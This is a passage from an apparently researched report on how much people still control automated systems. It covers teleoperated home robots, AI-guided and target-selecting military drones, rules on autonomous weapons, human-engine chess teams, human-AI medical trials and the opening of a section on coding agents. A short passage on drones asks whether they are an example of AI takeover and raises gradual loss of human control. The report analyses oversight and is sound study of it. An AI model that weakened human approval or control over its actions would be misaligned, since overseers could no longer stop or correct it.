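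This calculation assumes that the rate of collection never rises, so it is not a forecast. If 10,000 NEOs each recorded an hour a day, they would produce about 417 years of data annually and take 240 years to reach 100,000 years of data. With 100,000 robots, it would take 24 years. The calculation also assumes that a robot needs as many hours of data as a chatbot, and nobody knows whether it does.

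Goldberg's more durable point is that working robots are the best source of data, but general-purpose robots don't work well enough to be in service and collect it. He proposes starting with narrow jobs such as driving or sorting parcels, using conventional engineering alongside machine learning, and expanding from there. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years from its parcel-sorting machines. He has a commercial interest in this approach, but the figure is still a useful example of how fast a narrow service can collect data. Teleoperation offers 1X another solution, as long as customers tolerate the operator, because an operator can make a robot useful before its software can.

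### Can anything else supply the data?

Simulation can produce unlimited video with exact joint movements. Goldberg agrees that it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. He thinks it fails for hands, because gripping depends on friction, on tiny deformations and on contacts that are extremely hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

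A world model learns from large amounts of video to predict what will happen next. In January 2026, 1X introduced one that generates a short video of the task it has been given, then converts the video into movements. In demonstrations, NEO ironed a shirt, opened sliding doors and scrubbed a plate, apparently without first being shown how. 1X announced that NEO could now carry out actions "across countless scenarios", but that seems overstated because the robot still struggled to pour. It also needed 12 seconds of computing for every 5 seconds of movement.

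Ordinary video is the most serious alternative. Goldberg says YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it, but he argues that software can't recover finger movements from flat images precisely enough. Figure has tried to overcome this by commissioning its own footage, called Index, from people who film their daily activities with a phone app and wearable cameras. Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, according to Леви in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. At that rate, it gains 2,100 years of video a year and would reach 100,000 years in about 48 years. The footage contains no motor commands, so its size alone doesn't answer Goldberg's objection, and Figure had to show that it makes a robot better.

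### Thirty unfamiliar homes

On 17 September 2026 Figure published the strongest evidence so far that it does. The company took robots running a new model, Helix 2.5, into 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had never collected data. The robots had three chores, which they had learned from data gathered elsewhere. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules, which Figure fixed in advance:

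| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third, fabric smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 67% |
| Folding towels | All four corners within an inch of meeting | 3 minutes per towel | 62% |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 40% |

The success rates come from NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜*. Overall, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Evaluators scored the trials blind, gave no partial credit and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure. Figure used one fixed version of the software for each chore across all homes. A model with the same design and chore data but no training on Index succeeded in about 9% of trials.

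That comparison is good evidence that video of people can replace some robot data. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that Helix 2.5 matched its predecessor's success rate with half as much chore data, even though the older model had trained at the place where Figure tested it. Goldberg could still be right to doubt YouTube, since people recorded Index specifically to train robots. The robots also still needed some data for each chore, so the result doesn't show that video alone is enough.

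Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that Figure ran the test itself, chose the chores, and has not had the results peer-reviewed. The robots were also slow. Folding four towels took more than five minutes in a video described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务* (2026).

If each of the 14 toys carries the same independent chance of success, a robot that finishes the whole job 40% of the time handles each toy correctly about 94% of the time. To finish the job 95% of the time, it would need to handle each toy correctly about 99.6% of the time, making roughly one-seventeenth as many mistakes. Most housework consists of long chores like this, in which even a small error rate at each step makes failure likely.

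### What the makers say, and who is off camera

People who build robots tend to make more cautious claims than those in sales brochures. At the Robotics Summit in Boston in late May 2026, Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told AFP that most of the humanoids people see are teleoperated or stick to very specific paths and chores. Xinrui Bi of AgiBot, a Chinese humanoid maker, said robots can't yet run fully on their own at scale because there is too little data. AFP's report, carried by The Standard, also quotes John Black of Brain Corp, who called vision-language-action models and world models a black box that doesn't always behave the same way twice, and "nowhere close" to the safety levels required. Black's company sells robots that do one specific task, such as cleaning floors, so he is criticising a rival approach. Bi's admission is more telling because a humanoid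 maker has good reason to sound optimistic about humanoids.

An operator can catch some of the errors that worry Black, but only while connected. NEO's experts connect at scheduled times, so there may be nobody watching to stop the robot when it works alone. 1X relies partly on the robot's light body, soft padding and covered joints for safety.

Demonstrations can easily hide the operator, because a robot moves in much the same way whether a person or a program controls it. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests. According to SMARTmania, people were controlling part of this remotely, and Musk didn't mention it on stage. Some critics accuse 1X of hiding its operators too. InsideEVs quotes a blog post that calls NEO an act of "deception" because an operator performed every chore in a demonstration. The operator does seem to have done every chore,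 but "deception" is too strong, since 1X told journalists about its operators and sells their help as a feature.

A demonstration can also mislead when no one is steering the robot. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* shows a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without human intervention. According to Infobae, that model depended on data from the places where the robot would later work, so the video is weak evidence of how it would manage in a stranger's kitchen. Viewers of any demonstration need to know who was steering, whether the robot had trained in that room and how many attempts failed. Figure disclosed all three for Helix 2.5, which is a large part of why its 56% result is more informative than a flawless video.

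### Operator time per robot-hour

For a service like NEO, a useful intervention rate is the hours operators spend steering divided by the hours robots work. If a NEO works for four hours a day and an operator steers for one of them, the rate is 0.25. A fall to 0.05 over a year, with the robots doing the same chores to the same standard, would be strong evidence that home robots were moving from shared control and teleoperation towards full autonomy. If the rate stayed flat while 1X sold thousands more robots, the company would mainly be running a remote cleaning service.

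The ratio could also fall without the robots improving. Owners might stop booking sessions because they dislike being watched, or 1X might drop the chores that need the most help. Robots could spend more hours on easy jobs such as carrying cups. A company could help show whether its robots had improved by publishing the share of each chore that they finish unaided, alongside the operator hours.

No maker of home robots appears to publish the ratio. 1X gives no figure on its order page or in its launch statement, and Embodied AI gives none with its promise of autonomy within a month. Goldberg offers a rough equivalent for Ambi's parcel sorters, which drop a package "a few times an hour" and then need a person's help. Figure's test of three chores measures something close to the ratio because it allowed no help. In 44% of attempts, a household would have had to finish the job or call someone.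 1X could probably work out its own ratio easily, since owners book every expert session in advance.

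## Military drones when the radio link fails

Teleoperation needs a working connection, which the enemy in a war will try to break. The most common strike drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by radio while watching live video from the drone's camera. Both armies jam these links, and both have responded by letting software fly the last part of an attack. Ukraine's Defence Ministry still insists that a human decides whether to use force, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

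### How the pilot loses the drone

Jamming means broadcasting strong radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, which blocks the pilot's commands and the drone's video. Jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach a target, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of an article by the technology writer David Hambling. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

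Delay is another problem. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports lags of two to three seconds. A lorry moving at 40 km/h travels 22 to 33 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the lorry has already left.

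The usual solution to a lost radio link is what Ukrainian forces call last-mile navigation. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and confirms it. Software then tracks that target in the camera image and steers the drone to it, whether or not the pilot is still connected. Control mostly switches from the pilot to the software rather than being blended between them, although the pilot can make small corrections if the link survives.

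People still decide whether to launch, where to look and what to hit, but they hand over the steering to software. The software is most useful when the radio link fails. The pilot is then no longer a human on the loop, because they can't call off the strike even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target after the handover.

An army could build drones that abandon their mission when the radio link fails, much as a Waymo car is meant to pull over, but an enemy could then defeat them all with a jammer.

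### How often the drones hit

The best-known estimate comes from CSIS, which found that machine guidance raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It also found that one or two drones per target are often enough, where pilots had needed eight or nine. The two findings roughly agree:

- at a 15% success rate, 1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 7 drones per hit
- at a 75% success rate, 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3 drones per hit

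But the estimate rests on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the guidance, not on a controlled comparison. A strike can also count as a success if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may leave a tank damaged but not destroyed.

The rate without guidance is particularly uncertain because it depends on the pilot. CSIS gives 30–50% for highly skilled operators. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most units managed 30–50% and new pilots as little as 10%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Guidance that hits 75% of the time nearly doubles the success rate of a pilot who hits 40% of the time and multiplies it by five for one who hits 15%.

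The same official predicted the figure of about 80% in 2024, before AI guidance was common, and by March 2025 developers were claiming to have achieved it. A National Guard drone commander who had tested the technology reported mixed results, and Euromaidan Press said in the headline of its summary that human pilots remained superior. The agreement between these numbers may reflect one widely shared expectation more than several separate measurements.

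If jamming brings down half of all drones, software that fully overcame it would only double the success rate, from 15% to 30%. For that alone to raise the rate to 75%, jamming would have to bring down 80% of drones. So either jamming brings down far more than half, or the software also steers better than an ordinary pilot. CSIS's account at least partly supports the second explanation, since it lists pilot error, delay and moving targets among the causes of failure. If the software does steer better, armies would have a reason to keep it even without jamming.

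No comparable success rates for 2026 seem to be public. In September 2026 the Defence Ministry said hits using AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* describes this as an increase in strikes rather than hits. Without the number of launches, neither version shows whether the drones have become more accurate or just more numerous.

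AI-enhanced drones have become more numerous. Ukraine bought 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Trench Art dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range ones.

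The ministry also announced a trial of products from seven companies. Each drone had to lock onto a moving vehicle and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls, and a company passed if it scored at least two hits in three attempts. Six passed. If a drone hits with probability p, its chance of passing is

3p² − 2p³

If p = 0.75, each company has an 84% chance of passing, so about six of the seven would be expected to pass. The result is consistent with CSIS's estimate, but it would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 60% or 90%, because seven companies with three attempts each are too small a sample to distinguish these rates. Success rates in combat may also differ from those in a trial.

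### Drones that look for their own targets

Some newer drones also let the software choose the target. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, relays a BBC report on the Hornet, which Ukraine uses against Russian supply routes. Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, said Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a general area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them".

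This is a bigger change than last-mile navigation. People choose the area and train the software to recognise certain kinds of equipment, but the software picks which lorry to attack. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that systems in Ukraine typically did not find, select and engage targets independently, and The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeated the point in April 2026. If Brown is right, that description was out of date by May. It is unclear whether an operator approves the Hornet's final choice when a link is available.

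Russia is also making its drones more autonomous. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russian developers described one 2025 model as striking autonomously after operators had chosen the target. Ukrainian security experts cited in 24 Канал's *Самі знаходять цілі й несуть 90 кілограм вибухівки* say that some Russian drones now recognise and attack targets by themselves once jamming has cut them off completely. Neither account is firm evidence of how well the drones work, because developers promote their products and opponents may exaggerate the threat.

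| Type of drone | Who picks the target | Who steers at the end | Can a person call off the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted by radio | The pilot | The pilot | Yes, while the link works |
| Last-mile navigation | The pilot | Software | Only while the link works |
| Area search, as described for the Hornet | Software, within an area people chose | Software | Only if there is still a link |

In April 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder points out that "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous", and that people had steered the ground robots remotely in a comparable operation in December 2024. That earlier operation was more like NEO folding a sweater under an operator's control than like the Hornet.

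### Competition and a cable

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS describes replacing them with machines as "an existential necessity" for Ukraine's armed forces. Machine guidance also reduces the skill soldiers need. They can learn to use some of these systems in half an hour to a day, while flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. The military ultimately aims to maximise autonomy wherever it helps, leaving people only the decision to engage.

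Russia has its own version of this effort. Small Wars Journal's *CSIS Report* (2026) summarises CSIS's 2026 report on the country, which describes a cycle of applying available AI tools, testing them in combat and scaling up what works. Each side's progress gives the other a reason to hurry. Wanting more hits and fearing falling behind are enough to drive this, even if neither side wants machines to make decisions about killing. A commander who banned the added guidance on principle would have to justify the ban to pilots like the Ukrainian quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), who said that without it his unit "simply could not hit" what looked like a Russian tank.

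Still, an army can respond to jamming by replacing the radio link. Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable back to the pilot, so there is no radio signal to jam. They now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). This is strong evidence that jamming doesn't inevitably remove the pilot. It probably applies only at short range, since trailing a cable for 100 miles behind a drone like the Hornet would be impractical.

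Armies also have selfish reasons to keep people involved. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* doubts that operators will disappear in the short or even medium term. He says a system error on a 200-kilometre flight could turn a drone into a threat to friendly forces or civilians. This somewhat supports the claim that buyers favour AI they can control, but these buyers are also paying for weapons that keep operating after operators lose control.

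### An American directive and two more years of talks

The US Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that only steers to a target its pilot selected does not meet this definition, but the Hornet, as Brown describes it, seems to.

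The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This is weaker than requiring a human in the loop, because a commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area and the type of target, then leave the weapon to find and attack individual targets. The word "appropriate" lets the department adapt the rule to very different weapons, such as a missile defence system that has seconds to react and a drone that searches a road for an hour, but it also means the level of judgment could fall a long way without anyone clearly breaking the rule. The directive governs only American forces, and as of CSIS's 2025 report, Ukraine had no formal legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon.

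International rules are further off. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Instead, a five-day review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026 gave government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest.

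The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states must all agree. Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. Some observers and former military officials want countries to consider a separate process that doesn't need everyone's consent. That would probably produce a treaty sooner, but the countries that make many of these weapons could refuse to join.

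A diplomat quoted in CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said the military powers had "managed to impose many obstacles". The timetable is also slow compared with the growth in the weapons' use. Ukraine says its AI-guided hits rose tenfold in about eight months, while the experts have until late 2028 to produce a text.

### Approval in seconds

Suppose software outlines a vehicle on a screen and gives an operator three seconds to approve the strike. She is formally in the loop, but she may have no real authority. She has little time to look for civilians nearby, and she has learned that the software is usually right. If she refuses, she may lose the target, whereas a wrong approval may never be discovered. The Waymo agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was also in the loop, and made that mistake under easier conditions, with the car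 stopped and no enemy present.

One argument is that people exercise most of their authority over a weapon before anyone looks at the screen, as they do with an airbag. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where, and against what, and they can withdraw it if it goes wrong.

This reply is more convincing about the army's control than about the operator's. Commanders keep authority over the fleet because they can stop ordering launches. But an airbag fires on a physical measurement that engineers can test in advance, while a drone has to distinguish a military lorry from a civilian one in a blurred picture, possibly with decoys nearby. Withdrawing the drone after a mistake can't undo the deaths it caused. The operator can therefore have almost no say over a particular strike even when her army has full authority over the weapon.

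For the same reason, these drones are a poor example of takeover. They are narrow machines that recognise certain shapes and steer towards them, under the command of armies that chose to build them. CSIS found that even swarms, in which drones would coordinate with each other, were still limited to small experiments in 2025. The drones do show that people will reduce their own part in a decision when an opponent punishes delay, even if their stated policy is to keep it. Whether many such handovers across a society could add up to a gradual loss of control is a separate question.

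An army could measure how well its approval step prevents mistakes. It could record how often operators reject the software's choices, and mix civilian vehicles and decoys into training runs to see how many of these the operators catch in the time allowed. If they approve nearly all of the wrong targets, the approval step adds delay but does little to prevent mistakes.

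## Chess, and experiments on people working with AI

A person who checks a machine's choices, as some drone operators do, improves the results only if she stops more wrong choices than right ones. Chess has the longest public record of people working this way. Players have competed in teams with chess programs, or engines, since 1998, and for years the best teams did better than people or engines alone. Tournament results show roughly when that advantage disappeared.

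### Amateurs with three computers

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes his idea of having people and machines play as partners, to combine the best of both. He called it Advanced Chess and first tried it in June 1998, in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov. Each man had an hour per game and a computer running a chess engine, and made the final decision on every move. Each won two games and the other two were drawn, according to The Independent's *Chess* column, which called the match "rather pointless". The same kind of help did not make all players equal. A year later Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format, according to The Independent's chess column.

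In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed players any help from machines or other people. Two amateurs from New Hampshire won it, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. In the final they beat a grandmaster, Vladimir Dobrov, and his colleague, who was rated over 2600, by 2.5–1.5, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Their opponents also had computers. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent would expect to score about one point in 300 games.

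The amateurs used three ordinary computers and four engines. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two versions of Hydra, a supercomputer with special chess hardware, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reproduces the passage, in which he also credits the amateurs with skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions.

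A four-game final is weak evidence for a general rule, but later events fitted the rule fairly well. In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage of another freestyle tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Teams then overtook it in the final. Vasik Rajlich, who had written the engine Rybka and presumably knew its weaknesses, led the winning team, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

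*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a study by the computer scientist Ken Regan, used a 2013 engine to check the moves in about 850 performances by freestyle entrants from 2005 to 2008 and a similar number by engines alone. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the newer engine's choices, but their errors were slightly larger on average than those of the engines. So people probably added something in those years, though less than the tournament victories suggest.

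### When the person stopped helping

*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), a report by the director of a 30-player tournament, directly compares teams with engines running alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games against these engines, a score of 56%. Teams had the white pieces, which carry a small advantage, in slightly more than half of these games. With colours evened out, their score would be about 54%, which is worth roughly 30 rating points. Two equally strong sides would produce a gap as large as the unadjusted one about one time in 15, so this small lead might have been luck.

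A team won that tournament, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). By 2017 a person's help was no longer enough to win a similar event. An engine called Zor won, and the best team came third. A table posted during the event in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* shows Zor only half a point ahead of a team after 12 games.

Fast games may be unfair to people, who need time to consult their engines. Correspondence chess removes that excuse. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines. The main evidence here is the number of draws, because a player who could regularly improve on an engine's moves should sometimes beat opponents who merely copied theirs. CCLA, an American correspondence chess organisation, lists the results of the first 32 world championship finals, and the ICCF has reported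 the 33rd:

| World final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 93% |

The dip in the draw rate in the 32nd final is misleading because one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Excluding his games, 116 of 120 were draws, or 97%.

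During the 33rd final, a user of the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) half-expected that the only win would come from a player miscopying an engine's move. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and ten wins, all resulting from the sudden death of one competitor, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The ten winners share the title because they drew all their other games. By late August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the 34th final, and Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, notes that "unfortunately" all of them were draws.

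Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, says in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that people inspired and directed the important ideas in his recent games, and computers checked them. He thinks engines are still weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. He had good grounds for this view in 2017, when he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a move that seemed to lose a piece if an engine looked only a short way ahead.

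But Edwards's own account of the final, in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), is gloomier. He says he won only two games, one of them through a clerical error. His best example of human planning from the event is a slow manoeuvre against Sergey Osipov. Finishing it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50, so he tried another route and drew. He dates the change to the arrival of engines built on neural networks, which had taken over within about two years.

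The human partner therefore probably stopped adding measurable strength between about 2017 and 2022. Draws can't prove that the contribution is zero, because a person might still find better moves in positions that are drawn anyway. People could still improve on engines' play for about 20 years after an engine beat the world champion.

### When to overrule a better machine

A person can improve on the results of a machine that outperforms her if she is right often enough where the machine is wrong and can tell which cases those are.

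Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a person gets 80 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the cases divide up like this:

- both are right in 72
- only the machine is right in 18
- only the person is right in 8
- both are wrong in 2

They disagree in 26 cases. Whenever the person overrules the machine in one of the 8, the team gains a correct answer, and whenever she does so in one of the 18, it loses one. So

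team score = 90 + good overrides − bad overrides

Everything depends on how well she picks:

| How the person picks | Good overrides (of 8) | Bad overrides (of 18) | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrules the machine | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Always insists on her own answer | 8 | 18 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | 4 | 9 | 85 |
| Picks fairly well | 6 | 3 | 93 |
| Picks perfectly | 8 | 0 | 98 |

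The team beats the machine only if more than half of her overrides are right. Her confidence in an answer is a poor guide if she is equally confident in the 8 and the 18.

Suppose the machine improves to 99% accuracy and the person stays the same. In 1,000 cases the machine makes 10 mistakes. She is right in 8 of those, but she is also wrong in 198 of the cases that the machine gets right. If she picks as well as in the "fairly well" row, she makes 6 good overrides and 33 bad ones, so the team scores 963 out of 1,000, compared with 990 for the machine alone. Her overrides used to add three percentage points, but with the same skill they now subtract nearly three, because there are far fewer mistakes for her to correct. Something like this probably happened in chess.

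The calculation assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, which often overstates how much she can improve the results. If they get the same cases wrong, she has few opportunities for good overrides, however carefully she chooses them. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, but a doctor who overrules software to avoid missing a cancer might reasonably accept several extra false alarms.

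Players also fail to overrule engines when they should. In the 2014 tournament, Erdogan Günes passed over a winning queen check because his engines rated it about equal. His opponent, running a different engine, noticed how strong the check was while Günes was still thinking. According to Nickel, Günes had "too much faith in the engines".

A machine can also choose between the partners' moves. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) built simulated teams from Leela, a very strong engine, and Maia, a program that imitates human players. He found that such a team could do much better than either member alone. He then trained a neural network, without any chess expertise, to recognise which partner had the advantage in a position, and it chose better than a chess expert. If that holds for real players, a person could still contribute useful ideas but be worse than a machine at deciding when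 to use them.

### What the experiments found

A person who does better with AI than without it may still do no better than the AI alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, calls improvement over the person alone "augmentation" and reserves "synergy" for teams that outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. A study can detect synergy only if it measures all three.

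In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis in Nature Human Behaviour of 106 experiments comparing human-AI teams with people and AI working alone. On average, the teams showed no synergy, scoring 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two partners alone. If the better partner averages 80 points on a test where scores typically vary by 10, the team would average about 77.7. The teams did show augmentation, performing clearly better than people without AI.

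The average effect differed by type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose among set options, teams did about 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. In creation tasks, such as writing, they did about 0.19 better, though there were too few experiments to rule out a gain of zero. The difference may arise because a writer can keep half of a draft and replace the rest, rather than having to accept or reject it whole. Teams also tended to gain when the person was the better partner and to lose when the AI was, which is consistent with the override calculation.

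These experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of them tested AI systems far weaker than today's. Larger and more realistic trials have since appeared in medicine.

The largest is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software scored every scan for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Results published in 2025 showed that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. A more important result, on cancers that came to light between screenings, appeared in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening might have caught many of these cancers, which occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.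 This met the trial's goal of showing that the rate was no worse with AI.

This is excellent evidence that radiologists with software can do better than radiologists alone, with much less work. It can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software, because no group of women had their scans read by software alone. The software also decided which scans got a second reader.

A smaller trial, published by Ethan Goh and colleagues in Nature Medicine in February 2025, did test the machine alone. The researchers asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients described in written cases. Doctors who could use the AI model GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources. GPT-4 by itself scored about the same as the doctors using it, so the trial found augmentation without synergy. Written cases leave out examining the patient, which is probably where a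 doctor adds most.

Members of the public can do much worse with an AI model than the model does alone. In a trial of 1,298 people in Britain, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues asked participants to work out what might be wrong in invented medical scenarios. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than participants who used whatever they normally would at home. Participants often left out details the model needed or failed to take up a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the result shows a weakness in the override calculation, which assumes that the machine is given the facts it needs and that the person takes in its answer.

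Working with AI may also weaken people's own skills. A study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, published in August 2025, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, they would also be less able to catch the software's mistakes.

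### People who stay for other reasons

Whether a person should remain involved doesn't depend only on accuracy. Someone who doesn't improve it may still be needed because somebody must have the authority to stop the system, because the law requires someone who can be held liable, or because patients trust a doctor more than a program. Correspondence chess is an odd example, because players have complete authority to reject their engines' moves, but using it would mostly make their results worse.

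If a hospital keeps a doctor only for accountability but lets her freely overrule a 99% accurate program, she might cause 27 extra errors per 1,000 patients, as in the example above. The hospital could limit overrides to cases where she has information the program lacks, such as something the patient told her. It could also have doctors check a random sample of results and switch the program off if its error rate rises. As with the drones, people would then have authority over the program as a whole, but not necessarily over each result.

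### How far chess is a guide

avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, relays a sweeping prediction by the writer Gwern that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years, because the person soon becomes a liability. A commenter objected that nobody can generalise so easily from games with limited options and full information. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had used chess to argue the opposite, so they had generalised from it first.

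The objection is good. The rules of chess never change, both players see the whole board, and everyone agrees what counts as winning. An engine can play millions of practice games against itself and learn each result immediately. A screening programme has to wait a year or two to find out which cancers it missed, and its doctors may disagree about how many false alarms are worth one early diagnosis. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard chess as an exception for related reasons. Machines should take longer to reach 99% in work like cancer screening, if they reach it at all.

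However, slow feedback hurts people too. A radiologist who rarely learns how her overrides turned out can't easily get better at choosing when to override. The override calculation depends only on how often each partner is wrong and how well someone picks between them, so it isn't specific to chess. Speed doesn't explain much, since correspondence players have days to find an improvement and still can't win.

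Chess doesn't support Gwern's figure of ten years. Teams of people and engines still had a small lead over engines alone in 2014, 17 years after Deep Blue's victory, so a machine can outperform the best person long before that person stops being useful. The period could be much shorter where AI improves faster than chess engines did. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes people helping on some tasks and adding nothing on others, with the boundary moving as machines improve. In software, where people now review code that AI has written, automated tests expose some mistakes within seconds while others can stay hidden for months, so people may help with some parts of a single job and not others.

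## AI agents that write software and do AI research

An AI agent for software is a language model that can use a computer to read files, write and run code, and try again when something fails. A person describes the task and usually checks the result. People have handed programming to machines faster than driving or housework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company accepted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

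How long a task an agent can finish alone, and how often people still have to step in, show the human share of the work better than the amount of code people write. A person may write no code and still choose the problem, reject two attempts and find the bug in the third.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit, times people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The model may take much less time than that. The original tasks all involved software or research and took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

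METR ran each model about eight times on each task, then fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

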